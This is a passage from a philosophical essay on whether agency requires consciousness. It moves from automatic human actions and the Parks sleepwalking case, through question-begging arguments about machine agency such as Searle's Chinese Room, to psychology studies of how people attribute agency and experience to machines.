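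A third account, in Wu's *Movements of the Mind. Post 1*, starts from three plausible claims that conflict: intentional actions exemplify control, they also exemplify automaticity, and the two are incompatible. When you reach for a glass, you control which glass you reach for, but you don't intend the exact rotation of your wrist or how long the reach takes. Wu resolves the conflict by describing features of an action, instead of the whole action, as controlled or automatic. A feature is controlled at a given time if it is part of what the person intends, and otherwise it is automatic. A commenter, Dennis Polis, preferred to say that the decision is intentional and the body's execution of it is automatic. Wu replied that there is one action with many features, some controlled and some automatic.

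A movement nobody intended may still be an action. Wu thinks that to act is to solve what he calls a Selection Problem, in which someone could respond to more than one thing in more than one way. A person at a table might pick up or push away either a glass or a phone, and something has to favour one of those four responses. Her intention can do this, but Wu allows that an automatic bias can too. His view therefore seems to leave room for an action with no controlled features.

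### Driving, returning a serve and tapping a foot

Semler's driver, who brakes and steers without being aware of every press and turn, resembles a well-known earlier example from the philosopher David Armstrong. Armstrong described a long-distance lorry driver who "comes to" after some miles and realises that he hasn't been aware of what he was doing. The driver must have seen the road, or he would have crashed. Armstrong thought that he lacked only introspective awareness, a kind of perception of his own mental states. Philosophers dispute whether he also lacked experience of the road. Dennett suggested that such a driver may be conscious throughout and forget each moment almost at once.

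All three accounts agree that the lorry driver acts. He intends to reach the depot, he would brake for a deer, and he controls where he is going even if he presses the pedal automatically. Wu's *Experts and Deviants* makes attention central to control and treats distraction as a defect of agency. This seems right about the driver, who might miss his exit but is still driving. But he may not be an example of action without experience, because we know only that he didn't notice, or doesn't remember, what he was doing.

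Skilled players, by contrast, lack awareness because they don't have time for it. *Illusions of Intentionality* (Cambridge University Press, 2025) gives the example of a tennis serve that reaches the receiver in half a second. Visual information takes almost that long to reach consciousness. The receiver has to choose forehand or backhand, track the ball and swing, almost all before she consciously sees the ball's flight. Some researchers think conscious perception is faster, which would give her a little more time. On either estimate, she returns the serve on purpose, since she walked onto the court to play tennis.

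Practice makes some features of an action automatic in Wu's sense, meaning that the person no longer intends them. A learner driver intends each gear change, but a year later she changes gear while intending only to overtake a tractor. In *Movements of Mind. Post 2*, Wu finds the same shift in experts who search medical images for anomalies. They intend each search but not the individual eye movements.

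In all these examples, the automatic behaviour is part of something the person means to do. In 1980 the philosopher Brian O'Shaughnessy drew attention to behaviour that isn't. People idly move their tongues around their mouths or tap their feet to music, often without knowing it, and they have no reason for doing it. O'Shaughnessy called these movements sub-intentional acts and considered them genuine acts.

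The accounts disagree about whether the tapping is an action. It isn't intentional under any description, so on the causal theory it isn't an action unless the tapper has an unnoticed desire to keep time. That is possible, but the theory becomes very hard to test if theorists add a desire whenever one is needed. Frankfurt's account gives more support to O'Shaughnessy's view that the tapping is an action. The foot follows the beat and shifts when it hits the table leg, and the tapper can stop as soon as someone points it out, whereas nobody can stop their pupils from widening just by deciding to. For Wu, the tapping may be an action even though every feature of it is automatic. The tapping is therefore a better example of behaviour without awareness than the lorry driver's braking, but a less certain example of action.

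Rigato (2019) deals with such cases by treating agency as a matter of degree. She sorts self-initiated movements partly by how they feel to the person who makes them and puts what she calls sub-actional behaviours at the bottom. This may be a good way to classify what people do, but we can't use it to decide whether a being without feelings acts, because a scale based on how moving feels puts any such being at the bottom by default.

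### The man who drove in his sleep

Early on 24 May 1987, Kenneth Parks, a 23-year-old in Ontario, got up from the couch where he had fallen asleep, put on his shoes and jacket, and drove 23 kilometres to his wife's parents' home. He killed his mother-in-law with a kitchen knife and seriously injured his father-in-law. Then he drove to a police station and said he had just killed two people. Edwardh (2004), one of his lawyers, writes in *Sleepwalking as Non-Insane Automatism* that Parks had left his front door open, which he never did, and that most of the route was motorway.

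Five doctors testified for the defence that Parks was sleepwalking, and the prosecution did not contradict them. The jury acquitted him of murder and the judge acquitted him of attempted murder. In *R. v. Parks* (1992) the Supreme Court of Canada upheld both acquittals. The judges treated automatism as a lack of voluntariness. A crime requires a voluntary act as well as a guilty mind, and on this view Parks had not acted voluntarily.

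According to the medical evidence, a sleepwalker can't form intentions, understand what he is doing or stop himself, and nobody can make a plan while awake and then carry it out asleep. On the causal theory, Parks therefore didn't act. Someone with a generous view of belief might object that whatever steered him to one particular house must have contained information about where it was. But on most functional accounts, a state is a belief partly because it combines with the person's other beliefs and desires. Parks was fond of his parents-in-law and planned to have supper with them that day, yet nothing he felt or planned influenced what he did.

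Parks is a harder case for Frankfurt. The car stayed on the road, so something was correcting the steering. One of the doctors, Frank Ervin, said that in deep sleep the cortex is effectively in a coma. That leaves older structures, which in lower animals handle moving about, eating and responding to things. This is close to how Frankfurt's spider works. If the spider guides its legs, Frankfurt would need a reason to deny that Parks guided the car.

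Frankfurt can't answer that Parks lacked intentions or higher faculties, because on his view the spider can act without them. A more promising answer is that whatever controls the spider's legs is connected to the rest of the spider, including its hunger and its reactions to danger, while the mechanism that steered Parks was disconnected from almost everything that normally directs him. The same kind of control might then be enough for agency in an animal that has nothing more, but not in a person who does. This is only a sketch, and a full answer would have to explain in general when guidance belongs to the individual. Buehler tries to do this in *Guidance of Visual Attention*, drawing on psychological research.

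The Parks case is weak evidence that nobody can act without consciousness. According to the doctors, Parks had also lost the ability to intend and to stop, and either loss would explain the verdict. Nobody recorded his brain activity that night. Ervin was describing deep sleep in general, and Parks may have had experiences he didn't remember. Lord Denning's definition of an involuntary act, which the Supreme Court of Canada quoted, encourages the stronger reading because it covers both movements without any control by the mind, such as spasms, and acts by someone "who is not conscious of what he is doing", such as a sleepwalker.

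List also says that a sleepwalker fails to meet his conditions for free will. On the medical evidence, Parks would fail all three: he had no intentions, he couldn't have done otherwise, and no intention of his made a difference to what happened. Yet List thinks a zombie could meet them. If he is right about both, the sleepwalker doesn't fail them because he lacks experience. Levy would look for a lack of access consciousness instead. Madva (2019) notes in *Equal Rights for Zombies?* that Levy counts sleepwalking among the hard cases for theories of responsibility.

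The legal label is a poor guide to what happened inside Parks. In the English case of Burgess, a man hit a sleeping friend with a video recorder, apparently while sleepwalking. He was found not guilty by reason of insanity after a doctor testified that the condition was pathological and could recur. Another Englishman, Sullivan, attacked an elderly neighbour during an epileptic seizure. According to ILAE (2015), a set of lectures from the International League Against Epilepsy, the judge ruled that he could plead automatism only as the result of a disease of the mind. Sullivan and Parks may have had equally little control, but courts also have to decide whether to release someone who might do it again. The Canadian judges openly took public safety into account. Grant and Spitz, in *Criminal Law-Defences-Automatism-Accused Killing While Sleepwalking*, complained that the judgments still did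 not clarify the difference between sane and insane automatism.

### Seizures and a disobedient hand

In 1992 John Searle used older cases from the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield to argue that consciousness affects behaviour. One patient went on playing the piano after a seizure had begun. Another kept walking home through busy streets, and a third kept driving, though he might discover later that he had gone through a red light. EGW Writings' *Automatisms and Response to Environment* quotes a 1985 textbook chapter by the neurologist Jerome Engel, who also said that people may continue to wash dishes or drive during a seizure, and that they may respond to commands. However, they don't behave quite normally. ILAE tells doctors to ask witnesses about signs that include a glassy look, stereotyped movements and confusion.

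Searle thought Penfield's patients were totally unconscious, and concluded that consciousness gives ordinary behaviour a flexibility and creativity that theirs lacked. Block objected that they had also lost much of their ability to use what they perceived in thinking and planning. This loss would make anyone inflexible, whether or not they were still having experiences.

Unlike Parks, the man walking home had intended to go there before anything went wrong. A causal theorist can say that he acted on that intention if it was still guiding him. If the routine continued without it, he didn't act, even though he may have taken exactly the same steps. On Frankfurt's account, the driver's control is only partial, because something still corrects the car's position on the road but nothing is ready to stop it at a red light. Wu's account can't be applied until we know whether the intention survived,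 because only an intention would make the destination a controlled feature.

A patient with an anarchic hand, by contrast, is aware of everything the hand does. After certain kinds of brain damage, often to the frontal lobes or the fibres that join the two halves of the brain, one hand may make skilful movements that the patient doesn't want. The neuropsychologist Sergio Della Sala and colleagues described a woman at dinner who saw her left hand take fish bones from the leftovers and put them in her mouth. Patients like her know that the hand is theirs but deny that they are moving it, and some hold it down with the other hand.

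The three accounts agree that the woman at dinner isn't acting. None of her intentions caused her hand's movement or included any feature of it, and she doesn't guide the hand. She is aware of the movement but can't stop it, whereas the foot-tapper is unaware of her foot but can stop it when she notices. If only one of them is acting, it is surely the tapper, which suggests that control matters more than awareness. But the tapper has to notice her foot before she can stop it, so her control depends on at least the possibility of awareness.

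### Is there always a conscious agent in the background?

The argument from automatic action to nonconscious agency can now be set out in full:

1. A driver presses the brake without being aware of pressing it.
2. Pressing the brake is an action.
3. So there can be an action of which the agent is unaware.
4. So something that is never aware of anything could act.

The fourth step doesn't follow even if the first three are right. Pressing the brake may count as an action only because it serves the plan of a conscious person, who set out for home and would say so if asked. Without her, the pedal would just go down, as it would if a brick fell on it. The foot-tapper's movement serves no plan, but she is also a conscious person and could take control of her foot.

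The objection is right that the braking depends on the driver's plan. The plan makes braking at this junction useful, leads her to take another route if the road is closed, and lapses when she gets home. But it does all this while she is thinking about her sister's wedding, so being conscious of the plan doesn't seem to be what makes her braking an action. A machine could have an inner state that played the same role.

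The objector might say that the plan must at least have begun as a conscious decision. But suppose a woman sets off for the supermarket on a Saturday and drives to work out of habit. She didn't decide to go there, and turning left at the lights went against her plan. Turning left was still something she did, and she would have braked for a cyclist. Her habit may go back to conscious decisions she made years ago, but then the objector has to explain why a habit that worked in exactly the same way but had a different origin couldn't produce actions. Origins do sometimes matter. A perfect copy of a banknote is still a forgery, because only the central bank has the authority to issue money. The objector needs a comparable reason why plans must originate in consciousness.

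In a better version of the objection, a plan must be something its owner could consciously bring to mind. A follower of Smithies could say something similar about the beliefs behind the plan. This may be true, but it is a theory of plans and beliefs, and both its supporters and those who favor a functional theory can describe the driver's braking equally well. The braking example therefore gives people who reject a functional theory no reason to change their minds, and those who accept one already had a reason to think that a nonconscious agent was possible.

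The automatic cases are therefore better evidence about exercising agency than about having it. The driver exercises her agency without attending to the details. Parks did complicated things without exercising his agency, but he remained an agent throughout. Frankfurt's spider would be a better test of what it takes to be an agent at all if we knew that it had no experience, but we don't know that about the spider or about Allen-Hermanson's bees.

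### What does an automatic machine lack?

People often argue that a machine doesn't act because it only does things automatically. Sometimes they just mean that nobody has to operate it, as with an automatic door, but a machine that needs no operator may still act. If they mean that it can't correct itself, they are right about the robot that replays a recording of its motor commands, but wrong about a driverless taxi that steers round a fallen branch.

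In Wu's sense, a feature of behaviour is automatic when the intention leaves it out. If the taxi has no intentions, everything about its behaviour is automatic, but this only restates that it has no intentions. If its stored route counts as an intention, as it would on some functional accounts, its destination is controlled and the angle of its wheels is automatic. Your reach for the glass also has both controlled and automatic features, and it is an action.

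Someone might mean instead that the taxi can't respond to reasons for stopping what it is doing. We can test at least part of this by seeing whether it abandons the trip when a passenger collapses. Or they might mean that it isn't aware of anything, but then they need a separate argument that awareness is necessary for agency. The Parks case can't show this, because Parks lacked so much else besides awareness.

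Suppose the taxi's route planner and emergency systems fail on the motorway, but its lane-keeping program still works. The taxi is now in something like Parks's condition, steering competently with nothing to direct or stop it. A small warehouse robot that follows painted lines, and has only ever had the same lane-keeping program, is more like the spider. An engineer who examined only the steering would find no difference between the two machines. To tell them apart, she would have to examine what else each machine can do and whether its steering responds to those other abilities.

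## Do these arguments beg the question about machines?

Someone who says that a driverless taxi only follows its program may be giving a reason to deny that it acts, or may just be restating the denial. In the second case the argument begs the question, because only someone who already accepted the conclusion would accept the premise. Defenders of machine agency say that sceptics beg the question by assuming machines are mindless, and sceptics say that defenders do so by defining agency so that machines must have it.

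### A juror who hasn't made up her mind

An argument is circular if someone would have to accept its conclusion before having grounds for at least one of its premises. The premises of any valid argument together guarantee its conclusion, so that alone doesn't make an argument circular. A practical test is to imagine a juror who is undecided about whether any machine can act, and ask whether she could accept every premise while still undecided.

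Suppose someone argues that a driverless taxi doesn't decide to brake, because only something with a mind can decide and the taxi has no mind. If "mind" means whatever it takes to make decisions, we can't accept that the taxi has no mind until we have settled whether it decides. If "mind" means the capacity for experience, we can accept it, but we would still need a reason to think that only something with experiences can decide.

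A premise fails this test only if the juror has no reason to believe it apart from the conclusion. It can pass and still be false or poorly supported. The juror may also become less sure of a premise once she sees what it implies, as she might doubt a witness whose story turned out to imply something incredible.

### Is there nothing it is like to be an algorithm?

Zombies lack feelings by definition, but whether a real machine feels anything is a factual question. So when Véliz moves from moral zombies to algorithms, she needs the premise that there is nothing it is like to be an algorithm. She admits that she can't prove this. She adds that she can't prove that rocks feel nothing either, and that rocks may have some trace of consciousness if panpsychists are right. But she finds too little evidence that rocks or algorithms have minds, and she puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims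 that algorithms are sentient.

The juror could accept this premise, because it doesn't mention action. Even if it is true, a program that ranks job applicants might feel nothing and still act. Véliz presents the claim that algorithms are tools as a conclusion of her argument. She would be arguing in a circle if she also used it to support the premise that they feel nothing.

The premise could still be poorly supported. The comparison with rocks shows that being unable to prove that algorithms feel nothing is no special reason to suspect that they feel something. But a chatbot can describe a headache, while a rock does nothing that we would take as a sign of feeling in an animal. The description is weak evidence of feeling, since the chatbot learned to write from people who have headaches, but anyone who denies that the chatbot feels still has to account for it. The comparison therefore works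 badly for a robot that does everything people do, the machine most like a moral zombie, though it works well for a program that ranks applicants. Véliz accepts that we may need to be cautious if machines become very similar to us, but she thinks they would probably need bodies like ours.

Véliz's rule about the burden of proof doesn't fully support her conclusion. If nobody shows that algorithms are sentient, we shouldn't assert that they are, but her conclusion requires that they are *not* sentient. Similarly, a court that acquits a defendant for lack of proof hasn't established that he is innocent. Véliz could argue that hardly any objects feel anything, so a new kind of object probably doesn't either. But that argument depends on what we compare algorithms to, since until recently everything that could hold a conversation had feelings.

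Véliz also discusses a rival rule, which she associates with John Danaher and Robert Sparrow. Under this rule, if algorithms behave as we do, humility about what we can know should lead us to treat them much as we treat people. She replies that today's algorithms resemble us only in some tasks. The choice between the two rules depends partly on which mistake would be worse. Véliz worries that designers will escape blame, while someone else might worry about mistreating a being that can suffer. These worries are reasons to treat machines in a certain way, but they aren't evidence about what machines feel.

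Much of her argument does not need the disputed premise. The conditional "if a system feels nothing, it is not a moral agent" is not a claim about any actual machine, so stipulating that zombies feel nothing is harmless, like supposing in geometry that two sides are equal. Someone undecided about machines can accept the conditional based on their views about feeling and morality.

### Words that decide the case in advance

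Véliz introduces moral zombies as creatures who "act indistinguishably from us as moral agents", and says that an agent is roughly something that can be the source of action. Taken literally, these remarks imply from the start that moral zombies are agents. She presumably means only that they behave as moral agents do.

She notices the problem in other people's writing. She quotes the roboticist Noel Sharkey, who calls such terms "linguistic Trojan horses" because readers who accept them also accept the human concepts that come with them. Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen, for example, write that driverless systems make split-second decisions. Sparrow writes that autonomous weapons can choose their own targets, though he argues that the weapons are not responsible for what they do.

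James Moor's classification of ethical agents carries the same risk. A full ethical agent, his most advanced category, has consciousness, intentionality and free will, while an ethical impact agent, his most basic, only has to have effects that matter ethically. One example of the basic kind is the robot jockeys that replaced child riders in camel races in Qatar. Someone who grants that the robots spared children from harm may feel that she has also granted that they are agents of some sort, even though a vaccine also spares children from harm and is not an agent.

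Sceptics also use loaded words. "It just follows a program" counts against agency only if nothing that follows a program can act, and the word "just" makes that premise easy to miss. Véliz's claim that a woman's struggle with her groceries is an instruction to the robot, and not a reason, has a similar effect. Described more neutrally, the robot's cameras detect the strain in her arms, an inner state ranks her relief above the alternatives, and the robot offers to take the bags. The juror can accept all of this and still ask whether the robot has a reason to help. Calling the woman's struggle an instruction doesn't settle that question, since a person can be instructed to help and also have a reason to.

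A reviewer raised a related point with Véliz, that genes and culture program people too. She answers in a footnote that sentience helps people change their programming. Someone brought up in a religion may become dissatisfied and leave it, but an algorithm feels no dissatisfaction that could make it change course. Her argument then depends on the premise that a system without feelings can't revise its aims for a reason, not on the fact that the algorithm follows a program. The juror could accept that premise, but she would need an argument for it.

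The word "statistical" can mislead in the same way. Facal reports that Anandi Hattiangadi, a philosopher at Stockholm University, told the Montreal symposium that large language models are not agents. She said they have no beliefs, desires or intentions and are sophisticated statistical systems that reproduce patterns in language. If she meant that they lack beliefs because they are statistical, her argument requires the premise that no statistical system has beliefs.

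List cites Levinstein and Herrmann's argument against that premise. Training may reward a model only for predicting text, but accurate beliefs about the world might help it predict. People who need to get from Prague to Toronto do better with accurate beliefs about the route, and a system that has to solve such problems might too. List also cites a 2023 study in which Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found individual units inside language models that encode places and dates. Someone who thinks, like Smithies, that beliefs are dispositions to make conscious judgments won't count these as beliefs. But the argument and the findings show that a system's being statistical doesn't make it obvious that it has no beliefs. Hattiangadi has a better point when she says that behaving like an agent doesn't prove that something is one.

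If a thought experiment describes a system in loaded words, the remedy is to redescribe it in words that both sides accept and see whether the argument still works. Experiments are needed to find out whether loaded words sway people's judgements.

### Conditions copied from people

Wong says that many philosophers used to think only creatures with language could act, because action requires reason and reason requires language. He calls it chauvinistic to treat the conditions for healthy adult human agency as the conditions for agency in general. The old view excluded infants and dogs as well as machines. Today it would exclude dogs more readily than chatbots, because chatbots produce language.

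Wong finds a similar bias in physiology. Physiologists distinguish flexible actions, which the central nervous system controls, from reflexes, which they trace to the periphery. A machine whose control is spread evenly across many parts might have no centre. Wong says that anyone who denies that it is an agent for that reason must explain why such a design can't support agency. The Turing test ignores how a machine is built, but it is also biased, because it requires the machine to converse as a human does, and something could presumably act without doing so.

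Generalising from human beings is risky, but it isn't always circular. Someone who has seen only pendulum clocks might reasonably but wrongly conclude that every clock needs a pendulum. She would beg the question if she saw a quartz watch and insisted that it couldn't be a clock because it had no pendulum. She would do better to ask what the pendulum is for. It provides a steady rhythm, as the quartz crystal does in the watch.

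Barandiaran's account of agents as self-maintaining systems is less open to this objection. He told the symposium that current AI systems lack this kind of organisation, and suggested that they might be a form of intelligence without agency. Wong explains that such accounts rest on the idea that a system's goals are its own if they help keep it alive. The juror can consider this idea before deciding anything about machines, and can use it to work out what a machine would have to be like to count as an agent.

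Marion Korosec-Serfaty, who studies how people work with AI, used Aristotle's distinction between natural things, which have an internal source of purpose, and artefacts, which get their purposes from someone else. She placed current AI systems closer to artefacts. If an artefact is by definition something whose purposes all come from others, the juror must decide whether an AI system has purposes of its own before she can call it an artefact. She can avoid that step by defining an artefact as anything people have made, but then she needs a reason to think that nobody could make a thing with its own purposes.

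Wong may himself assume too much when he says that we would "surely" withdraw the label "agent" from a system that behaved like one if we found nothing in its architecture to support the label. Someone who thinks agency consists in the right pattern of behaviour would keep the label, and Wong gives her no reason to withdraw it.

### Definitions that guarantee a nonconscious agent

A definition can also decide the case in the machine's favour. Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, give three criteria for being an agent, and a spam filter could meet all of them:

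- An interactive system changes its state in response to a stimulus, as the filter does when an email arrives.
- An autonomous system can also change its state without a stimulus. The filter might re-sort old messages overnight.
- An adaptable system can change the rules by which its state changes. The filter does this when it learns from the messages that its user marks as junk.

A system meets these criteria only relative to a "level of abstraction", the set of features that an observer chooses to consider. At the user's level, the filter changes its rules. An engineer who looks at the whole program may see one fixed procedure that updates stored numbers. If so, the filter is not adaptable at her level, and therefore not an agent.

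Floridi and Sanders treat morality as a threshold on what the observer can measure. An agent is good if all its actions respect the threshold and evil if any action violates it. For a hospital pump that adjusts its own settings, the threshold might be a maximum dose. They call this approach "mind-less morality", and it appeals to them partly because it avoids the question of whether artificial agents have mental states.

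If someone inferred from this that moral agency doesn't require consciousness, the juror should object that this was already part of the definition. Floridi and Sanders can reply that they have independent grounds for the definition, since it lets people discuss harm done by software, animals and organisations without first settling what has a mind. They acknowledge the drawback that it makes the class of moral agents much larger. This is a legitimate defence. "Whales are mammals by definition" is a poor argument on its own, but biologists had good reasons to group whales with other animals that breathe air and suckle their young.

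The grounds also have to suit the purpose. Those that Floridi and Sanders give are suitable for monitoring harmful software, but not for deciding whom to blame. Their method does not by itself favour machines, since *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) uses the same levels of abstraction to show differences between computers and human moral agents.

Dennett also builds the answer into a definition. In a passage that List quotes, he says that anything "usefully and voluminously predictable from the intentional stance" is by definition an intentional system. Taking the intentional stance means treating a system as having beliefs and desires in order to predict it. List thinks this definition makes agency depend too much on the observer, and he prefers to treat the stance's success as evidence of agency. A driving licence is similarly evidence that someone can drive, though being able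 to drive doesn't consist in having one.

List's change is an improvement because the juror can now ask how good the evidence is. A licence is good evidence because an examiner has watched the person drive. The intentional stance has a good record with people, whose agency she doesn't doubt, but she can't check its record with machines without already knowing which machines are agents. A chatbot that learned from the writing of agents might sound like an agent whether or not it was one. List can answer that beliefs and desires, as he defines them, are just states that represent the world and the system's goals, so evidence of such states is evidence of agency. But then his conclusion depends on his definition of belief, which a follower of Smithies would reject.

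### The Chinese Room

The best-known dispute in which each side can accuse the other of begging the question began with Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale had written programs that answered questions about stories. Given a story in which a man is served a burnt hamburger and storms out of the restaurant without paying, such a program could answer that he didn't eat the hamburger, even though this isn't stated in the story. Some researchers concluded that the computer literally understood the story.

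Searle imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of English rules for which symbols to hand back in response to others. The rules identify the symbols only by shape. His answers become as good as a native speaker's, yet he doesn't understand a word of Chinese. Searle argued that a computer running the same program has nothing he lacks, so it understands nothing either. His conclusion is about understanding, but it also affects agency on theories that require an agent to have reasons. Wong notes the objection that a system with no understanding can't have reasons.

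An older example raises the question of agency more directly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, Alan Turing described a chess program in 1948 that a person could carry out by following written instructions. The operator needn't know how to play, or even that the strings she writes down are chess moves. She clearly acts, since she writes each string on purpose. But if a move attacks the queen, she doesn't attack it intentionally, because she doesn't know there is a queen. Either the system of operator and instructions attacks it intentionally, or nothing does.

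Defenders of machine understanding answer Searle in a similar way, with the systems reply. They say the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rules and the scratch paper, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle responds that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. If someone says that a subsystem in his head understands it, Searle answers that their only grounds are that the man gives the right answers by following a program, and the example was meant to test whether that is enough. He concludes that the systems reply "simply begs the question".

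Searle is right that critics beg the question if they argue that the system must understand Chinese because it passes the Turing test. A neutral judge can't grant that passing the test is enough. But a critic can object to Searle's argument without claiming that the system understands anything. Searle goes from "the man doesn't understand" to "nothing there understands", and the critic only has to ask why that follows. If Searle answers that nothing else there *could* understand, he begs the question himself.

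The philosopher David Cole gives a reason to doubt that step. He imagines that each of his neurons is conscious and perhaps thinks only in Chinese. The neurons would find it implausible that together they produce someone who understands English, but they would be wrong. The man in the room may be in the same position as one of these neurons. Cole's example works less well against the version in which the man has memorised the rules, because there the man contains the system instead of being one of its parts. The dispute is then about whether something inside a person could understand what he himself doesn't, and the juror has no reason to agree with either side.

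Searle also says that his car and his adding machine understand nothing because "they are not in that line of business". The juror can probably accept this about an adding machine, but she can't assume that every computer is like one in this respect. Searle's better argument doesn't require his opponents to share his reactions. If having inputs, outputs and a program were enough for understanding, his stomach would understand things too, since it can also be described as processing information. His opponents therefore have to explain which programs produce understanding and why.

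### People consist of mindless parts too

Long before computers, Gottfried Leibniz imagined enlarging a thinking machine until a visitor could walk into it as into a mill. The visitor would find only parts pushing one another and nothing that could explain a perception. People now say something similar about transistors. List replies with a passage from Dennett, who says that a person is an assemblage of roughly a hundred trillion cells and that each is a mindless little robot. This gives a parity argument:

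1. People are agents.
2. People consist entirely of mindless parts.
3. So consisting entirely of mindless parts doesn't rule out agency.

The juror can accept the first premise. Some philosophers reject the second, including Leibniz, who concluded that perception must belong to simple substances and not to anything made of parts. A panpsychist might say that cells are not entirely mindless. But the juror can take a view on either matter without first deciding anything about machines, so the argument doesn't beg the question.

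The argument shows only that "it's just transistors" is a bad objection, since we could say "it's just neurons" about ourselves. It doesn't show that a machine acts, because a bicycle pump also consists of mindless parts and nobody thinks that it acts. Searle could accept every step, because he thinks that neurons produce minds through specific biological powers that no program has. List concludes only that the mechanical make-up of an AI system does not *by itself* rule out free will, and then asks whether the system meets his other conditions.

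### One argument rewritten

Consider an argument about a program that ranks job applicants:

1. The program is a kind of zombie, which acts as we do but feels nothing.
2. Zombies only go through the motions of morality.
3. So the program is not a moral agent.

The juror can't accept this as it stands. "Zombie" makes the lack of feeling true by definition, "acts" concedes that the program is an agent, and "only go through the motions" assumes that it isn't a moral one. An argument closer to Véliz's own reasoning avoids these faults:

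1. If a system can't have experiences that feel good or bad, nothing matters to it.
2. If nothing matters to a system, it can't act for moral reasons.
3. If a system can't act for moral reasons, it is not a moral agent.
4. There is little reason at present to think that this program has experiences that feel good or bad.
5. So there is little reason at present to think that it is a moral agent.

Each premise can be disputed, but the juror could accept all of them while undecided about machines. Véliz supports the first premise by quoting David Shoemaker, who says that a person who couldn't feel would be unable to care, so all options would be on an equal footing for her. That is evidence about people and may not carry over to other designs, but it assumes nothing about machines.

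The new conclusion is much weaker. It concerns one program and the present evidence, and it leaves open whether that program is a moral agent and whether any algorithm could be one. It also depends heavily on how sure the juror is of the first three premises. If she is certain of them and thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that the program feels anything, she can give at most a 5 per cent chance that it is a moral agent.

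If she is only 60 per cent confident that all the premises are true, and thinks their truth has no bearing on whether the program feels, the upper limit rises to 43 per cent. That is 5 per cent of 60, which is 3, plus the 40 per cent chance that at least one premise is false, in which case the argument sets no limit. She may put the figure far lower for other reasons, such as the program's inability to ask whether its rankings are fair. But even proof that the program feels nothing would lower the limit only to 40 per cent.

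## How reliable are the judgements that these cases draw out?

The undecided juror's conclusion depends on how much she trusts each premise, and many premises in this debate come from people's reactions to cases. The robot that replays its motor commands seems to be a wind-up toy, and nothing in Searle's room seems to understand Chinese. Philosophers call such reactions intuitions. *The Thought Experiments are Rigged* (Adleberg, 2013) defines an intuition roughly as a judgement, or an inclination to judge, for reasons that we can't find by introspection. Psychologists look for those reasons instead by changing one detail of a case, such as how a shape moves or what a story calls its main character, and seeing whether people's answers change.

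### Seeing agents in triangles

In 1944 Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a two-and-a-half-minute film in which two triangles, one bigger than the other, move about inside a box with a circle. They asked 34 viewers to write down what happened, and according to Adleberg 33 of them freely described the shapes as agents. At least one wrote about men and women in a complicated social exchange. The one viewer who described the film in geometric terms called the shapes "it" and "they", but wrote "he" once near the end.

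The viewers presumably didn't believe that a triangle wanted anything. They may have told a story about a fight just because it was the easiest way to describe the film, but Adleberg thinks they were also inclined to see one. When two triangles push at each other and back away, she is immediately inclined to see a fight, even though she knows there isn't one, just as two lines in an optical illusion can look unequal to someone who has just measured them and found them equal. The film is good evidence that it takes very little to incline people to see an agent, but poor evidence about what they conclude on reflection.

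Shapes that travel in straight lines at a constant speed rarely have this effect, perhaps because a simple push would explain their motion. In 1999 Paul Bloom and Csaba Veres replaced each shape with a group of shapes that moved together. Viewers still attributed intentions and desires to the groups, and they counted each group as one character.

Arico, Fiala and colleagues (2011), in *The Folk Psychology of Consciousness*, proposed that such cues also affect judgements about experience. On their "AGENCY model", eyes, distinctive movement or interactive behaviour lead people to classify a thing as an agent in a minimal sense, and this automatically inclines them to think it is conscious. To test the model, they gave people two seconds to accept or reject each of 120 pairings of a thing with a property, such as an insect with feeling pain. Adleberg reports that people accepted pain, happiness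 or anger in 70 per cent of the trials about insects, 10 per cent of those about plants, and 6 per cent of those about vehicles or moving natural objects. People took longer to deny that insects had these feelings than to deny that vehicles or moving natural objects did, as if they had to overcome an initial inclination to say yes.

These results fit the model but do not establish it. The participants read words rather than watching anything move, and the researchers compared insects with other kinds of thing instead of adding eyes or movement to one kind. People also know that insects are animals with brains, which might explain their answers.

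If the model is right, cases of agents without experience are harder to judge. A reader who vividly pictures an agent will be inclined to think it is conscious, so an agent without experience may seem contradictory to her. That impression could come entirely from how people classify things, in which case it would not show that the concept of agency includes experience.

### Planning without feeling

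Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner seemed to find in 2007 that people separate agency from experience quite easily. According to *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025), participants saw pictures and short descriptions of 13 characters, including a baby, a robot and God, and answered questions about their mental abilities. The answers varied along two dimensions, which the researchers called experience (such as feeling fear) and agency (such as planning and self-control). Participants rated frogs and fetuses high in experience and low in agency, and rated God and robots the opposite way.

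Arico and colleagues reply that they use "agency" in a weaker sense. A frog doesn't plan, but it moves, has eyes and reacts to things, which is all their model requires. Robots are a harder case because many of them have these features too, yet people think they feel very little. Adleberg suggests that people override their first inclination because they know robots are mechanisms. She thinks a barista who had never heard of robots would take R2-D2 from *Star Wars* to be conscious if it rolled into the coffee shop. This may be right, but a theory that can explain every exception by an overridden inclination needs independent evidence of the inclination. Researchers could look for it by timing how long people take to deny that R2-D2 feels pain.

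Joshua Knobe and Jesse Prinz reported a similar separation in judgements about groups in 2008. People found it natural to say that a company intends to release a product or believes that its profits will rise, but odd to say that it is feeling great joy. These answers fit the view that a company can be an agent without having experiences. However, a company never laughs or winces, so people may have been responding to its lack of emotional behaviour rather than to what it is made of.

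People's judgements of AI systems show the same pattern. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* describes research in which people rated ChatGPT higher on agency than on experience, and raised both ratings after seeing its responses to three short prompts. In another study it describes, people rated each of several AI systems higher on agency than a human fetus, but lower on experience. They also rated each system lower on agency than a frog. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that someone can attribute agency to a system without attributing experience to it.

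But people don't always deny experience to chatbots. *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites a survey in which 67 per cent of 300 US residents attributed some level of consciousness to ChatGPT. That figure includes people who thought it had only a little.

These studies give Semler some support, because ordinary people apparently see no contradiction in something that plans but hardly feels. The support is limited because "agency" is the researchers' label for a set of abilities. Someone can say that a robot is good at planning, just as they might say that a calculator is good at sums, without having a view on whether the robot acts.

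### Does a look at the machinery hide the agent?

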